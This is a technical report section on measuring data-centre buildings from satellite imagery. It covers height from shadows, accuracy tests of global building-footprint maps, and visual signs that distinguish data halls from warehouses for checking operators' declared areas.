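Balogun and colleagues class GlobalBuildingAtlas and 3D-GloBFP as static, so a data centre built in 2024 will be missing from both, and its site may show the outline of an earlier building. A recent release date is little help if the images are old. Microsoft (2022) reported that its outlines came from images taken between 2012 and 2021, and that it dated an outline only where it could determine the date. The documentation of *google microsoft open buildings*, which combines the two companies' maps, gives 2014 to 2023 for Microsoft's later images.

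The maps also share some outlines. Overture Maps includes outlines from OpenStreetMap, and Zhu and colleagues merged outlines from OpenStreetMap, Google and Microsoft with their own. If a building has exactly the same shape in two maps, both may contain the same drawing.

Some products give the built-up area in each cell of a grid instead of drawing outlines. *TEMPO* (Glazer, Hacheme and colleagues, 2025) estimates building density and height for every quarter from 2018 to mid-2025, with pixels 37.6 m wide. The example would cover about 14 pixels, enough to show roughly when it appeared but too few to measure it. According to Balogun and colleagues, data at this resolution are public only for selected areas, and the global version has 100 m pixels and covers only the last quarters of 2020 and 2023. The European Commission's Global Human Settlement Layer has a layer for 2025, but it is projected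 from older images, so it cannot show that a particular building exists.

Guidi and colleagues started with 675 addresses from Baxtel, a data-centre information company, and placed each one on a rooftop. They then looked for the building outline around that point in a March 2024 release of OpenStreetMap and checked it against aerial and satellite images. They obtained areas for only 403 sites. They suggest that some addresses may have pointed to another building on the campus, and that some buildings were probably too new to appear on the map or in the images.

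Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *IM3 Open Source Data Center Atlas* takes American data-centre sites from OpenStreetMap and sorts them into points, buildings and campuses. A campus polygon can include car parks and open ground, so its area is a poor measure of floor space.

### Height

The number of storeys usually has to come from the building's height, and shadows are the cheapest way to measure that. On level ground:

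height = shadow length × tan(sun's elevation)

The image's metadata normally includes the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon. With the sun at 40 degrees, a 12 m wall casts a shadow 14.3 m long. Misjudging the shadow's length by one 50 cm pixel changes the estimated height by only 0.4 m.

Larger errors come from measuring the wrong distance. The analyst must measure the shadow along the direction of the sunlight, for example from the foot of a corner to the tip of that corner's shadow. If the sunlight crosses the wall at 45 degrees, the strip of shadow beside the wall is only 10.1 m wide. Using that width as the shadow length gives a height of 8.5 m, which is too low.

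The roof can also hide part of the shadow. This happens when the satellite and the sun are on the same side of the building, because the roof then leans over the shaded ground. If they are in exactly the same compass direction, the formula becomes:

height = visible shadow ÷ (1/tan(sun's elevation) − tan(off-nadir angle))

At 25 degrees off-nadir, only 8.7 m of the 14.3 m shadow is visible. The simple formula gives a height of 7.3 m, and the corrected formula gives 12 m.

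The lean also gives the building's height, which equals the lean divided by the tangent of the viewing angle. At 25 degrees, a 50 cm error in the lean becomes a 1.1 m error in height. At the same angle, the average error of *LoDEOT*, 1.6 to 2.6 m on the ground, would become 3.4 to 5.6 m in height, which could be a whole storey.

Stereo images show the building from two directions. If the two satellite views are tilted 15 degrees in opposite directions, the 12 m roof appears to shift by 6.4 m relative to the ground, or 13 pixels at 50 cm per pixel. An error of one pixel in measuring this shift changes the estimated height by 0.9 m. The two images should be close together in date, because construction between them can make the comparison unreliable.

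Laser scanning from aircraft (lidar) is more precise. It measures the heights of the roof and the ground, and the difference is the building's height. Zhu and colleagues used public lidar from governments in developed countries, but found none for Africa because of the cost. Elsewhere, they estimated heights from satellite images, with root-mean-square errors of 1.5 to 8.9 m depending on the continent. This measure gives extra weight to large errors. Litwintschik counted heights for only 225 million of the 1.41 billion buildings in even the January 2026 edition of Microsoft's map.

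### From height to gross floor area

Height alone does not determine the number of storeys. A 12 m building could have one storey, two of 6 m or three of 4 m. The example's gross floor area would then be 20,400, 40,800 or 61,200 m².

Data halls often have higher ceilings than offices, to make room for cables, pipes and airflow, so an analyst should not assume an office's storey height. A tilted image may show rows of windows or outside stairs that help in counting storeys, but street photographs or permit drawings are better. A parapet or a screen around rooftop equipment can add to a building's apparent height without adding a storey. For example, a 3 m screen would make a 12 m building with two 6 m storeys appear 15 m high, or two and a half storeys.

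Missing one storey understates the floor area by 50 per cent in a two-storey building, 33 per cent in a three-storey building and 25 per cent in a four-storey building. The first two errors are larger than the error from misplacing every edge by 10 m, and the third is still far larger than any error an analyst is likely to make when tracing a roof in a 50 cm image. Counting two storeys where there is only one doubles the calculated floor area.

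Guidi and colleagues do not describe a step for counting storeys when they take an area from OpenStreetMap. A two-storey building measured this way would appear to have half its true floor area. They preferred Baxtel's floor areas where available, which was for 392 of the 675 sites.

Many buildings have storeys of different sizes. If a strip 20 m deep at one end of the example building has two levels of offices and the rest has one level, the extra office floor adds 2,040 m², or 10 per cent. A full basement would add another 20,400 m² without changing the roof, the shadow or the lean.

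### Plant rooms, canopies, tents and empty shells

An enclosed plant room on the roof adds floor area that the building's outline does not show. One measuring 60 by 20 m would add 1,200 m², or 5.9 per cent, to the floor area in the example. Open-air chillers on the same roof would add no floor area.

Canopies have the opposite effect. A canopy 5 m deep over loading doors along the whole long side would add 1,000 m², or 4.9 per cent, to the outline but no enclosed space. If the canopy is lower than the main roof, its shorter shadow may reveal it.

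A tent can also house servers. An analyst can measure its roof like any other, but a tent can go up or come down quickly, so the measurement may be accurate only for a short time before and after the image was taken. Whether the operator should include the tent depends on the wording of the declaration.

An empty shell looks the same as a finished data centre if the image shows only the roof. The shell already has its full gross floor area, but the operator may truthfully report little computer-room area until it installs equipment. Hyperscale sites typically consist of modules of about 2,000 m² each, according to Guidi and colleagues. A building the size of the example could hold about ten modules, and the operator might fit them out over several years.

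Even in a full building, offices, corridors, storage, battery rooms and electrical rooms take up an unknown share of the floor. If the example building has one storey and computer rooms fill 40 per cent of it, as in the earlier invented data centre, they cover 8,160 m². At 60 per cent they cover 12,240 m², which raises any power estimate based on computer-room area by half. Without interior plans, an analyst can rule out a declared computer-room area only if it is larger than the building could hold.

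## Testing building outlines against ground truth

An analyst who traces a roof, or downloads its outline from a ready-made map, needs to know how far the measured area could be from the true one. Researchers test this by comparing outlines with ground truth, meaning reference data they take as correct. Most of the buildings in these tests are houses, so a map can score above 90 per cent and still have the wrong area for a data centre or leave it out.

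### Choosing the reference and the sample

Land surveys are usually the most accurate reference. Poland's official topographic database, which takes most of its buildings from the national land register, places them to within 1.5 m. That is accurate enough for testing 10 m satellite images but rather coarse for testing sharper ones. If every wall of the 200 by 102 m hall from the previous section were 1.5 m too far out in the database, the reference area would be 4.5 per cent too large. Tracing every wall one pixel too far out in a 50 cm image would cause only a third of that error.

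Laser scans record height, so software can separate a grey roof from grey paving. *An unsupervised, open-source workflow for 2D and 3D building mapping* (2022) used scans with four or five points per square metre to map Denver and New York. Building outlines drawn from scans can be too small, so the workflow widens each one slightly at the end.

Where there is no survey or scan, researchers use outlines that people draw on sharp images. Lahrichi and colleagues used a set drawn by 30 analysts. A colleague and then an expert reviewed each analyst's work. The images date from 2010 to 2020, and clouds hide buildings in some of them. Each image is about 225 m wide, so the example hall would fit inside one only if it were almost exactly centred.

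The reference should also be independent of the map under test. Balogun and colleagues warn that Overture Maps may score too well in their test, because some outlines in both Overture and their reference data come from OpenStreetMap volunteers. OpenStreetMap also has missing buildings and misaligned outlines, which Zhu and colleagues found when they paired its outlines with satellite images to train their models. They had to inspect every pair by hand.

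The sample determines which buildings the score describes. Balogun and colleagues tested maps in 135 study areas, many in the Global South, and weighted each area equally so that the largest cities would not dominate. But small buildings still dominate within each area. When they analysed errors by building size, their largest size class started at 180 m², and the example hall is 113 times that size.

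### Matching outlines and counting errors

Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap of the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area the two cover. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not touch. Most studies count a building as detected if the IoU is at least 0.5, and allow each predicted outline to match only one real building. Precision is then the share of predicted outlines that match a real building, and recall is the share of real buildings that have a match. Many studies combine the two into an F1 score:

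F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller outline, and the total area covered cannot be less than the larger one. The IoU is therefore never more than the smaller area divided by the larger, which limits the possible area error:

| IoU | Lowest possible area error | Highest possible area error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −50% | +100% |
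| 0.75 | −25% | +33% |
| 0.90 | −10% | +11% |
| 0.95 | −5% | +5% |

An outline of half the hall, or one twice its size, can thus count as a correct detection. An outline with the right area can also have an imperfect IoU. At 25 degrees off-nadir, a perfect tracing of the hall's roof has the right area, but its IoU with the footprint is only 0.90 because the building leans in the image. Still, *LOD1 3D City Model from LiDAR* (2025) found that a building's area error generally falls as its IoU rises.

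Suppose the test area contains the example hall, at 20,400 m², and 99 houses of 100 m² each. The hall makes up 1 per cent of the buildings but 67 per cent of the building area. The table shows four possible results, assuming that every outline the model produces is in the right place.

| Result | Recall by building | Recall by area | Error in total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| All houses found, hall missed | 99% | 33% | −67% |
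| All houses found, outline covers half the hall | 100% | 66% | −34% |
| All houses found, hall split into three equal parts | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Hall found, all houses missed | 1% | 67% | −33% |

In the second row, the model has perfect precision and recall by building, but a third of the building area is missing. In the third row, the area is exactly right, but the hall counts as missed because each part has an IoU of 0.33.

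If a model draws one outline around two such halls 10 m apart, the outline has an IoU of 0.48 with each hall. Precision and recall are then both zero, although its area is only 4.9 per cent too large.

Some studies calculate precision and recall from pixels instead of buildings, which amounts to counting by area. The error in total area then follows directly from the two scores:

predicted area ÷ true area = recall ÷ precision

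If precision and recall, measured by area, are both 80 per cent, the total building area is correct because the area wrongly marked as building equals the building area missed. The errors for individual buildings may still be large.

### The publishers' own figures

For its map of the United States, Microsoft reports a precision of 98.5 per cent and a recall of 92.4 per cent, counted by building. According to a copy of the documentation on ecosyste.ms, the evaluation set contained about 15,000 buildings, and pixel precision was 94.0 per cent and pixel recall 95.5 per cent before software turned the pixels into polygons. The pixel figures imply that the total mapped area was 1.6 per cent too large at that stage.

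*Mapping Africa's Buildings with Satellite Imagery* (Quinn, 2021) reports that Google's researchers labelled 1.75 million buildings by hand to train the model behind Open Buildings, Google's map of building outlines. Each outline has a confidence score. A user who keeps only the high-confidence outlines gets fewer false buildings but loses more real ones, so precision and recall depend on the threshold chosen. Gonzales, who compared Google's map with Microsoft's, notes that Google suggests confidence thresholds for 80, 85 and 90 per cent precision. For Africa, Microsoft reports 94.4 per cent precision, and both companies report a recall of roughly 70 per cent, which means they miss about three buildings in ten.

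### Independent tests in American cities

*A rasterized building footprint dataset* checked Microsoft's building outlines in three large American urban areas. Precision was close to Microsoft's own figure, and recall was high for buildings larger than 200 m². This suggests that the map includes most large buildings, but many buildings above 200 m² are ordinary shops and large houses.

Touzani and Granderson (2021) ran a larger test in *Open Data and Deep Semantic Segmentation for Automated Extraction of Building Footprints*. They trained their own model on official building outlines from 15 cities and five counties, then compared both its results and Microsoft's map with about 364,000 official outlines in Newark, Houston and New York. The last column of the table is calculated from their pixel scores using the formula above.

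| City | Map | Outlines as a share of true buildings | Pixel precision | Pixel recall | Implied error in total area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newark | Microsoft | 56% | 0.88 | 0.82 | −7% |
| Newark | Touzani and Granderson | 92% | 0.88 | 0.81 | −8% |
| Houston | Microsoft | 73% | 0.90 | 0.76 | −16% |
| Houston | Touzani and Granderson | 94% | 0.94 | 0.75 | −20% |
| New York | Microsoft | 17% | 0.84 | 0.92 | +10% |
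| New York | Touzani and Granderson | 40% | 0.93 | 0.90 | −3% |

In New York, Microsoft's map had 20,939 outlines for 120,886 buildings but covered 92 per cent of the building area, because it drew whole blocks as single buildings. In Houston, Touzani and Granderson's model produced nearly the right number of outlines, but their total area was a fifth too small.

Their own model's high score in New York calls for some caution because 60 per cent of the New York images were in its training data, though they had kept Newark and Houston out. The official outlines were also imperfect, since some cities' data were five to ten years old and the images had no dates.

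The study also reports a "mean IoU", which averages the score for buildings with the score for background. Background is easier to classify, so the mean is higher than the score for buildings. Microsoft's mean IoU in Houston is 0.79, but its precision and recall imply an IoU of about 0.70 for buildings alone.

### Independent tests of global maps

Balogun and colleagues matched individual buildings at an IoU of 0.5, or 0.25 for one of their reference sets. The table gives the median across their study areas.

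| Map | Precision | Recall | F1 | Error in total area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overture Maps | 0.720 | 0.926 | 0.786 | +9.3% |
| GlobalBuildingAtlas | 0.533 | 0.721 | 0.564 | +12.4% |
| 3D-GloBFP | 0.462 | 0.449 | 0.458 | −4.5% |

3D-GloBFP has the worst detection scores and the smallest area error. More than half of the real buildings were missing from the map, and more than half of its outlines matched no real building, but the missed and false areas nearly cancelled out. The map might be a reasonable choice for estimating a city's total building area, though it would be a poor choice for measuring one hall.

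Overture's matched outlines had a median IoU of 0.965, which by the rule above means an area error of less than 4 per cent. The mean was only 0.782, so some matches were much worse. Shared data may explain part of the high median, since an outline copied from the reference fits it perfectly.

Lahrichi and colleagues compared the building area in each cell of a grid instead of matching individual buildings. On a grid with cells about 77 m wide, TEMPO's total building area was 6.7 per cent too low. The absolute errors in individual cells added up to 34 per cent of the true building area. GlobalBuildingAtlas had almost the same summed cell error, and its total was 11.7 per cent too low.

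Balogun and colleagues found that Overture typically overstated building area by 9 per cent, whereas Lahrichi and colleagues found that it understated area by 20 per cent. The two studies differ in study area, method and reference data. Lahrichi and colleagues' reference outlines include façades, which makes the maps look too small. The age of the reference images would have the opposite effect, because buildings completed after the images were taken appear only in the newer maps. Neither percentage can safely be used to correct the area of a particular building.

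Some studies compare two maps with each other, which measures agreement rather than accuracy. Balogun and colleagues report that in *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (2025), which covers five cities, the mean IoU between Microsoft's and OpenStreetMap's outlines ranged from 0.84 in Houston to 0.46 in Caracas. They also cite a 2024 comparison of four maps in Africa by Chamberlain and colleagues, in which most pairs had an IoU between 0.40 and 0.60. Low agreement means that at least one of the maps is wrong, but two maps may agree only because they share outlines.

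### Oblique views and resolution

SpaceNet is a series of public competitions in analysing satellite images, and its fourth round tested models on images taken from different angles. IQT's *SpaceNet 7 results overachieving pixels* compares that round's results on near-vertical images with results from later rounds. With 50 cm images, recall rose with building size up to about 120 m², then levelled off. With the seventh round's 4 m images, recall was much lower overall and levelled off only for buildings above about 1,000 m². The example hall is far larger than both sizes, so a model's failure to find small houses in these tests is weak evidence that it would miss the hall.

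Oblique views also affect houses more than large halls. At 45 degrees off-nadir, the roof of a house 5 m high and 10 m square appears 5 m out of place. If a model traces the roof perfectly but the reference shows the footprint on the ground, the IoU is 0.33 and the test counts the house as missed. The roof of the 12 m high hall appears 12 m out of place, but the IoU is still 0.79 if the shift is across the building's width. A lower score at steep angles may therefore reflect displaced houses rather than wrong areas. Counting the hall's visible wall as roof is a greater danger, and the score would not reveal it because the IoU can stay well above 0.5.

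In *Building footprint extraction and counting on very high-resolution satellite imagery*, Nurkarim and Wijayanto (2022) tested a detector on images of Paris and Khartoum, one city seen from almost directly above and the other at an angle. Average precision, which summarises precision across different levels of recall, was 74.7 per cent in Paris and 56.2 per cent in Khartoum. The cities differ in so many other ways that the test cannot isolate the effect of the viewing angle.

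### Large industrial roofs

Several studies found that models have trouble outlining large roofs. In Denver, the laser-scan workflow achieved an IoU of 0.818 against the city's official map, compared with 0.773 for Microsoft's outlines. Shopping malls and warehouses were among the buildings where Microsoft's map was least accurate. The study suggests that the training data may contain too few such buildings, or that small image tiles may again be the cause. The examples come from tiles that the researchers picked because the two maps differed sharply there, so they do not show how often the problem occurs.

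Quinn reports that Google's model tended to split large urban buildings into pieces. *GBSS* (2024), which describes a global training dataset, also says that models tend to break up large buildings and miss small ones.

The most detailed results for industrial areas come from much coarser images. Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*, trained models on Sentinel-2 images of the Warsaw region from 65 dates between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models on eight areas of about 6.25 km² each, using Poland's topographic database as the reference. The median IoU, calculated over all pixels in each area, was 0.53 in the industrial area and 0.28 to 0.34 in the suburban and rural ones.

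Large warehouse halls were relatively easy to detect, and most detections looked right when compared with the reference. But the models missed parts of some halls with uniform roofs, and they can confuse a roof with the paving around it. They overestimated the total building area in all eight test areas, including the industrial one.

Season made a large difference. Across all eight areas, the median IoU for images with atmospheric correction was 0.43 in August and 0.17 in December. The industrial area's worst result was 0.08. The researchers attribute the seasonal difference to low sun, long shadows and changing snow cover. They had trained the December model on a snowy scene, and it did badly when there was less snow. They recommend using images from May to August, which should suit places with a similar climate but may not suit Texas or the Gulf.

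To test whether 10 m pixels were causing errors by blurring building edges, the researchers separated the errors within about 3 m of an edge from the rest in one image. This edge zone contained only 30 per cent of all errors, even though the model found just 44 per cent of the pixels just inside the edges, compared with 70 per cent in building interiors. The other errors were missed interiors and false detections farther away, which better edge placement would not fix.

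### Which errors matter for a large hall

The table applies common errors to the example hall. The edge error repeats a case from the previous section, and the other dimensions are invented.

| Error | Example | Effect on the hall's measured area |
|---|---|---|
| New building missed | The map's images are older than the hall | −100% |
| Adjoining roofs merged | Two halls 10 m apart share an outline, and the analyst takes it for one hall | +110% |
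| One roof split | The analyst uses one of three equal pieces | −67% |
| Paving mistaken for roof | A loading yard 20 m deep runs along the long side | +20% |
| Outdoor equipment mistaken for buildings | Twenty generator housings, each 12 by 3 m | +3.5% |
| Edges misplaced | Every edge is 0.5 m too far out | +1.5% |
| Shed added | One false outline of 30 m² | +0.1% |

Missing, merged and split roofs are the worst errors for a data centre, but an analyst who looks at a recent image will usually notice them. Paving included in the outline by mistake is harder to notice if the yard and roof are the same colour. The outline that includes the loading yard has an IoU of 0.84 with the true outline, so a normal test would count it as correct.

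Outdoor equipment can lower a model's precision sharply while adding little to the measured area. Quinn lists shipping containers among the objects that models confuse with buildings, and a generator housing can look much like a shipping container. If a model outlines the hall correctly but also outlines 20 generator housings as buildings, precision by building falls to 5 per cent, while the total area is only 3.5 per cent too large.

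Small errors in building outlines matter mainly for houses. Moving every edge outward by 0.5 m adds 21 per cent to the area of a house 10 m square. In the three footprint maps that Balogun and colleagues tested, false outlines had a median area of between 58 and 72 m², and between 71 and 81 per cent of the outlines in the 20–40 m² class were false. Such errors lower a map's score considerably but would barely change the measured area of a data centre.

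Scores also fall in regions unlike those in the training data. Lahrichi and colleagues used R², which is 1 when a map reproduces all the variation in building area between cells. For TEMPO, GlobalBuildingAtlas and Overture, R² was 0.81 to 0.92 in the Americas and Oceania but 0.57 to 0.77 in Africa and Asia. Overture's total for Asia was 37 per cent too low. The study's reference data include no European images. Quinn found that Google's model did worse in deserts, where buildings blend into the ground, which could matter for data centres in the Gulf. For a large hall, the main regional risks are that the map omits it or fails to distinguish its pale roof from bare ground.

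When reference data is out of date, a correct detection can be counted as an error. For example, finding a hall that opened in 2024 lowers a model's measured precision if the reference dates from 2022. Balogun and colleagues measured this effect for one settlement map by replacing its newest version with the one closest in date to the reference. The F1 score rose by 0.060 on average and by up to 0.351. Romaszewski and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding places where buildings had changed during the study. This made their comparison fairer, but it also removed the new construction that matters most for data centres.

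### A test set for data centres

None of these studies tests data centres as a separate class, and their scores apply only partly to them. If a large hall is older than a map's images and stands in a well-mapped region, the map probably contains it. The scores do not show how accurate the hall's mapped area is, because they mostly come from small buildings and an IoU threshold of 0.5 allows large errors. They also give little evidence of how accurately an analyst can trace one roof by hand in a sharp image, since most of them measure models and maps.

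A conclusive test would use several hundred data-centre buildings with recent land surveys or as-built drawings. The operators' declared areas could not serve as ground truth, because analysts want to check those figures. The 403 American hyperscale sites that Guidi and colleagues studied would be a useful starting list, but their areas come from OpenStreetMap, so using those areas as ground truth would unfairly favour any map that includes the same outlines. The surveys should be accurate to about 10 cm, which would limit the reference error for the example hall to 0.3 per cent. They should also record the walls and the roof edge separately.

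The sample would need buildings from several regions and climates, including some completed in the past year. It should also include halls that stand close together, pale roofs beside pale paving, and roofs covered in equipment. Operators often repeat a design across a campus, so a model trained on one building could do unusually well on its neighbour. To prevent this, the researchers would put all the buildings on a campus in the same set, either training or test.

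The test would use images of each building at 30 cm, 50 cm, 3 m and 10 m resolution, taken as close as possible to the survey date, with sharp images from at least two angles. Two people would trace each roof without knowing the surveyed area. Their outlines, and those from models and ready-made maps, would all be compared with the survey to show how much accuracy hand tracing adds.

The most useful result would be the signed area error of every building, rather than an average F1 score. Researchers could then report the range that contains 95 per cent of the errors, and count missed, merged and split buildings separately. If none of 300 randomly chosen buildings had an area error above 10 per cent, they could be 95 per cent confident that such errors affect fewer than 1 per cent of similar buildings. If they tested only 60 buildings from a region and found no such errors, they could be equally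 confident only that the rate there is below about 5 per cent.

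## Telling a data hall from a warehouse

An accurate outline gives a building's area but not its use. The 200 by 102 m hall in the previous two sections could just as well be a distribution warehouse, because both kinds of building are usually large rectangles with flat roofs. FAS notes that data halls often have white or pale roofs to keep heat out, but so do many warehouses. An analyst therefore has to look at the equipment on the roof and around the walls. This works well for large, finished sites at a known address, but much less well for small sites or for searching a whole region.

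### Equipment and loading docks

Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Each of these also occurs at other kinds of site, so finding all three is stronger evidence than finding only one.

Air-cooled chillers stand in rows, and each has many small fans on top. Cooling towers stand in rectangular clusters and have a few much larger fans. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis has both. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, but their cooling towers are outside.

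Many ordinary buildings need cooling too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government survey of commercial buildings in which 43 per cent of those larger than about 18,500 m² had a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. If every data centre had one, seeing a cooling tower on a building the size of the example hall would multiply the odds that it is a data centre by only 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.43). On a smaller building, the odds could rise 33-fold. The survey figures combine warehouses with hospitals and offices, but warehouses probably have far fewer cooling towers, so a tower in a logistics park should be stronger evidence of a data centre.

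Backup generators look like long, thin, pale boxes without fans, evenly spaced along the side of the hall. Their exhaust stacks may be visible in a sharp image. Lorry trailers parked at a warehouse's loading docks also form a row of long, pale boxes. A second image from another week is usually enough to tell them apart, because trailers come and go. Gas turbines, which some sites use as their main power source, are larger than backup generators and have cylindrical exhaust stacks that appear as circles from above.

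An outdoor substation contains transformers, steel frames (gantries) and metal conductors (busbars). The thin frames can cast sharp shadows across the concrete. A switchyard looks similar but usually has no transformers, since it redirects power without changing the voltage. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the whole substation may be indoors. The cables to the hall may run underground, which leaves no visible link between the substation and the hall.

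FAS considers a large building at a supposed data-centre site to be probably a warehouse if it has only trucks and loading areas around its edges. One or two docks are weak evidence of a warehouse, because a data hall also needs somewhere to unload servers. Car parks are a poor guide, as the Colossus data centre has a large one.

| Sign | Why a real data centre may lack it | What else can look like it |
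|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | It uses cooling towers, or the chillers have not arrived | Chillers on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| Cooling towers | It uses air cooling | Cooling towers on offices and factories |
| Row of backup generators | It has little backup power, or keeps the generators indoors | Parked trailers, shipping containers |
| Substation | The substation is indoors or some distance away | A substation that serves a neighbour |
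| Few loading docks | It occupies a former warehouse or factory | Any large building that handles few goods |

A refrigerated warehouse is especially hard to tell from a data hall because it also needs a lot of cooling and power. The best clue is its long row of loading docks.

Analysts can also spot cooling equipment but mistake its type. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The site was a data centre either way, but the mistake led to an unrealistic power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

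### Missing and misleading signs

A standard Amazon data-centre building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own AI processors. An analyst who looked only for fans could mistake it for a warehouse. Backup generators can show that it is a data centre, as they do at Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, where FAS identifies them in a satellite image. Because Amazon repeats its designs, Epoch's analysts could confirm the Mississippi site by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They expect buildings without visible cooling to become less practical as servers use more power per square metre.

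Colossus occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory, so a map drawn before xAI moved in would correctly show a factory with the same outline. The analyst at FAS concedes that the hall might not be identifiable on its own. The three substations, the cooling equipment and the rows of generators around it identify it. Comparing images from before and after a building's conversion is especially useful, since a factory rarely adds so much electrical and cooling equipment at once.

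Equipment near a data hall may serve it only in part or not at all. One of the three substations at Colossus was there before the data centre and supplied only 8 MW of the data centre's first 150 MW. An analyst who counted that substation's whole output could have greatly overestimated the data centre's power capacity. Beside the Ajman construction site, a white-roofed rectangular building houses a power station belonging to the local utility. An analyst who did not know this might mistake it for a data hall or a substation for the new site.

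Conversely, a data centre's power plant can be on a separate site. Colossus 2, xAI's larger Memphis site, draws power from its own gas plant about 1.5 km away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. An analyst who examined only the data centre's plot would miss the plant. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument unrelated to the building map of the same name, detected the plant's exhaust gases. The instrument's pixels measure 2 by 4.5 km, so one pixel could contain both the plant and the data centre. The gas shows that something nearby is burning a lot of fuel, but not which building uses the electricity.

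The signs fade as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten describe three sizes:

- At about 10 MW, a data centre fits in a building of roughly 2,000 m² and needs large cooling towers or a big chiller plant, which would be unusual for a building that small.
- At 1 MW, it can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or a supermarket.
- At 100 kW, it fits inside a 12 m container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units.

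The EU's reporting scheme starts at 500 kW, so it includes many sites that an analyst could not tell from ordinary commercial buildings. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kW. Sites above 10 MW, which are large enough to have distinctive cooling, would therefore make up 1 to 13 per cent of those above 100 kW, although they use a much larger share of the power.

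Timing matters as well. Until the cooling equipment arrives, even a very large data hall can look like an unfinished warehouse.

### Confirming, classifying and searching

How much evidence an analyst needs depends on the task. Confirming a declared site means checking whether the building at the stated address could be what the operator says it is. Classifying a building means deciding what it contains without a reliable claim about it. Searching means looking through a whole region for undeclared data centres.

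To confirm sites, Guidi and colleagues checked that each address on their list fell on a building that "could reasonably be" a hyperscale data centre. Standard designs and campus layouts helped them. The test was adequate for removing bad addresses from a commercial list, but it would be too lenient for checking an operator suspected of lying.

The same visual evidence leads to very different conclusions in the three tasks, because a declared site is much more likely to be a data centre to begin with. The calculation uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

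odds after a positive result = odds before × recall ÷ false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is the share of other buildings that a method wrongly flags as data centres. If a method has 95 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, a positive result multiplies the odds that a building is a data centre by 47.5. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Task | Chance of a data centre before looking | After a positive result | After a negative result |
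|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a declared site | 90% | 99.8% | 31% |
| Classifying a doubtful building | 50% | 98% | 5% |
| Searching a region | 0.5% | 19% | 0.03% |

In this example, a declared data centre with no visible signs still has a 31 per cent chance of being real. The analyst should look for permits or street photographs before accusing anyone.

The 19 per cent in the last row comes from an imagined region with 100,000 large buildings, of which 500 are data centres. The method finds 475 of the 500. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 99,500 buildings, or 1,990. Of the 2,465 flagged buildings, 475, or 19 per cent, are data centres. If the region had a million large buildings and still only 500 data centres, precision would fall to 2.3 per cent.

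Finding all 500 data centres (perfect recall) would raise precision only slightly, to 20 per cent. To reach 90 per cent precision, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

A second check is a more realistic solution. If an analyst examined all 2,465 flagged buildings in sharper images, again with 95 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, about 451 data centres and 40 other buildings would remain, giving a precision of 92 per cent. This optimistically assumes that errors in the two checks are unrelated. A refrigerated warehouse with its own substation could look like a data centre in both. At SkyFi's prices for the smallest archive orders at 16–30 cm resolution, the images would cost about $277,000 to $431,000 if every flagged building needed its own order. Buying them for all 100,000 buildings would cost at least $11 million.

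### Automated classification

Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, a master's thesis at South Dakota State University, tried to automate this using 79 scenes from the American satellite Landsat 8. Buskirk described the pattern around a point in two ways. One counts sharp changes in brightness by their strength and their distance from the point. The other measures how brightness varies around a series of rings. Neither depends much on which way a building faces. Buskirk then used these descriptions to train a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into classes. Landsat's colour pixels are 30 m wide, so the example hall would cover about 23 of them and its chillers would be invisible.

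Idaho National Laboratory's *Automated Infrastructure and Dependency Detection via Satellite Imagery and Dependency Profiles* describes a neural network that classified nine kinds of critical infrastructure in aerial photographs of the United States, with an average accuracy of 90 per cent. The project summary does not list the nine kinds, so this figure cannot be taken as a result for data centres. The researchers also tried to detect parts of facilities, such as the transformer in a substation. Average precision across four types of facility ranged from 10 to 70 per cent, which is discouraging for data centres because the parts matter more than the building.

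*APERTURE* (Mondal, Batra and Mall, 2026) uses a newer method that identifies a facility by its parts. A language model describes what each kind of facility should contain, such as the chimney and coal heap of a coal-fired power station. An AI model that can interpret images then estimates how likely it is that each part is visible, using both the whole image and a close-up of the area most likely to contain the part. The method chooses the facility type with the highest average score.

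In a test on 800 sites in the United States, India and China, the average F1 score across the classes was 80 per cent with an open model and 96 per cent with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers erased three characteristic parts from each of 90 images, the score for the correct class fell by 0.43 on average, so the method was responding to those parts and not just to the surroundings.

The six classes were coal-fired power stations, nuclear power stations, sewage works, oil refineries, liquefied natural gas terminals and steelworks, and did not include data centres. Adding data centres would be easy, because the method needs only a written description of their parts and no new training. In a separate experiment on 100 brick kilns that had changed to a cleaner design, adding text about the new design raised the average score for recognising the change from 0.34 to 0.73. The obvious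 parts to list for a data centre are chillers, generators and a substation, but Mondal and colleagues did not test such a description.

The most relevant public benchmark, *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026), includes data centres among its 18,756 Sentinel images of infrastructure from around the world. Each image is 600 m wide, with 10 m pixels and a facility at its centre. Guthrie and colleagues trained several models to classify the facility, and kept the training and test sites in separate blocks of land 200 km wide so that neighbouring buildings would rarely end up in both sets.

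The best model, DINOv3, had an F1 score of 0.776 for data centres, behind only its scores for airports and railway stations. It beat models designed for satellite images, even though it was trained on ordinary photographs from the web. A small network trained from scratch scored 0.518 for data centres.

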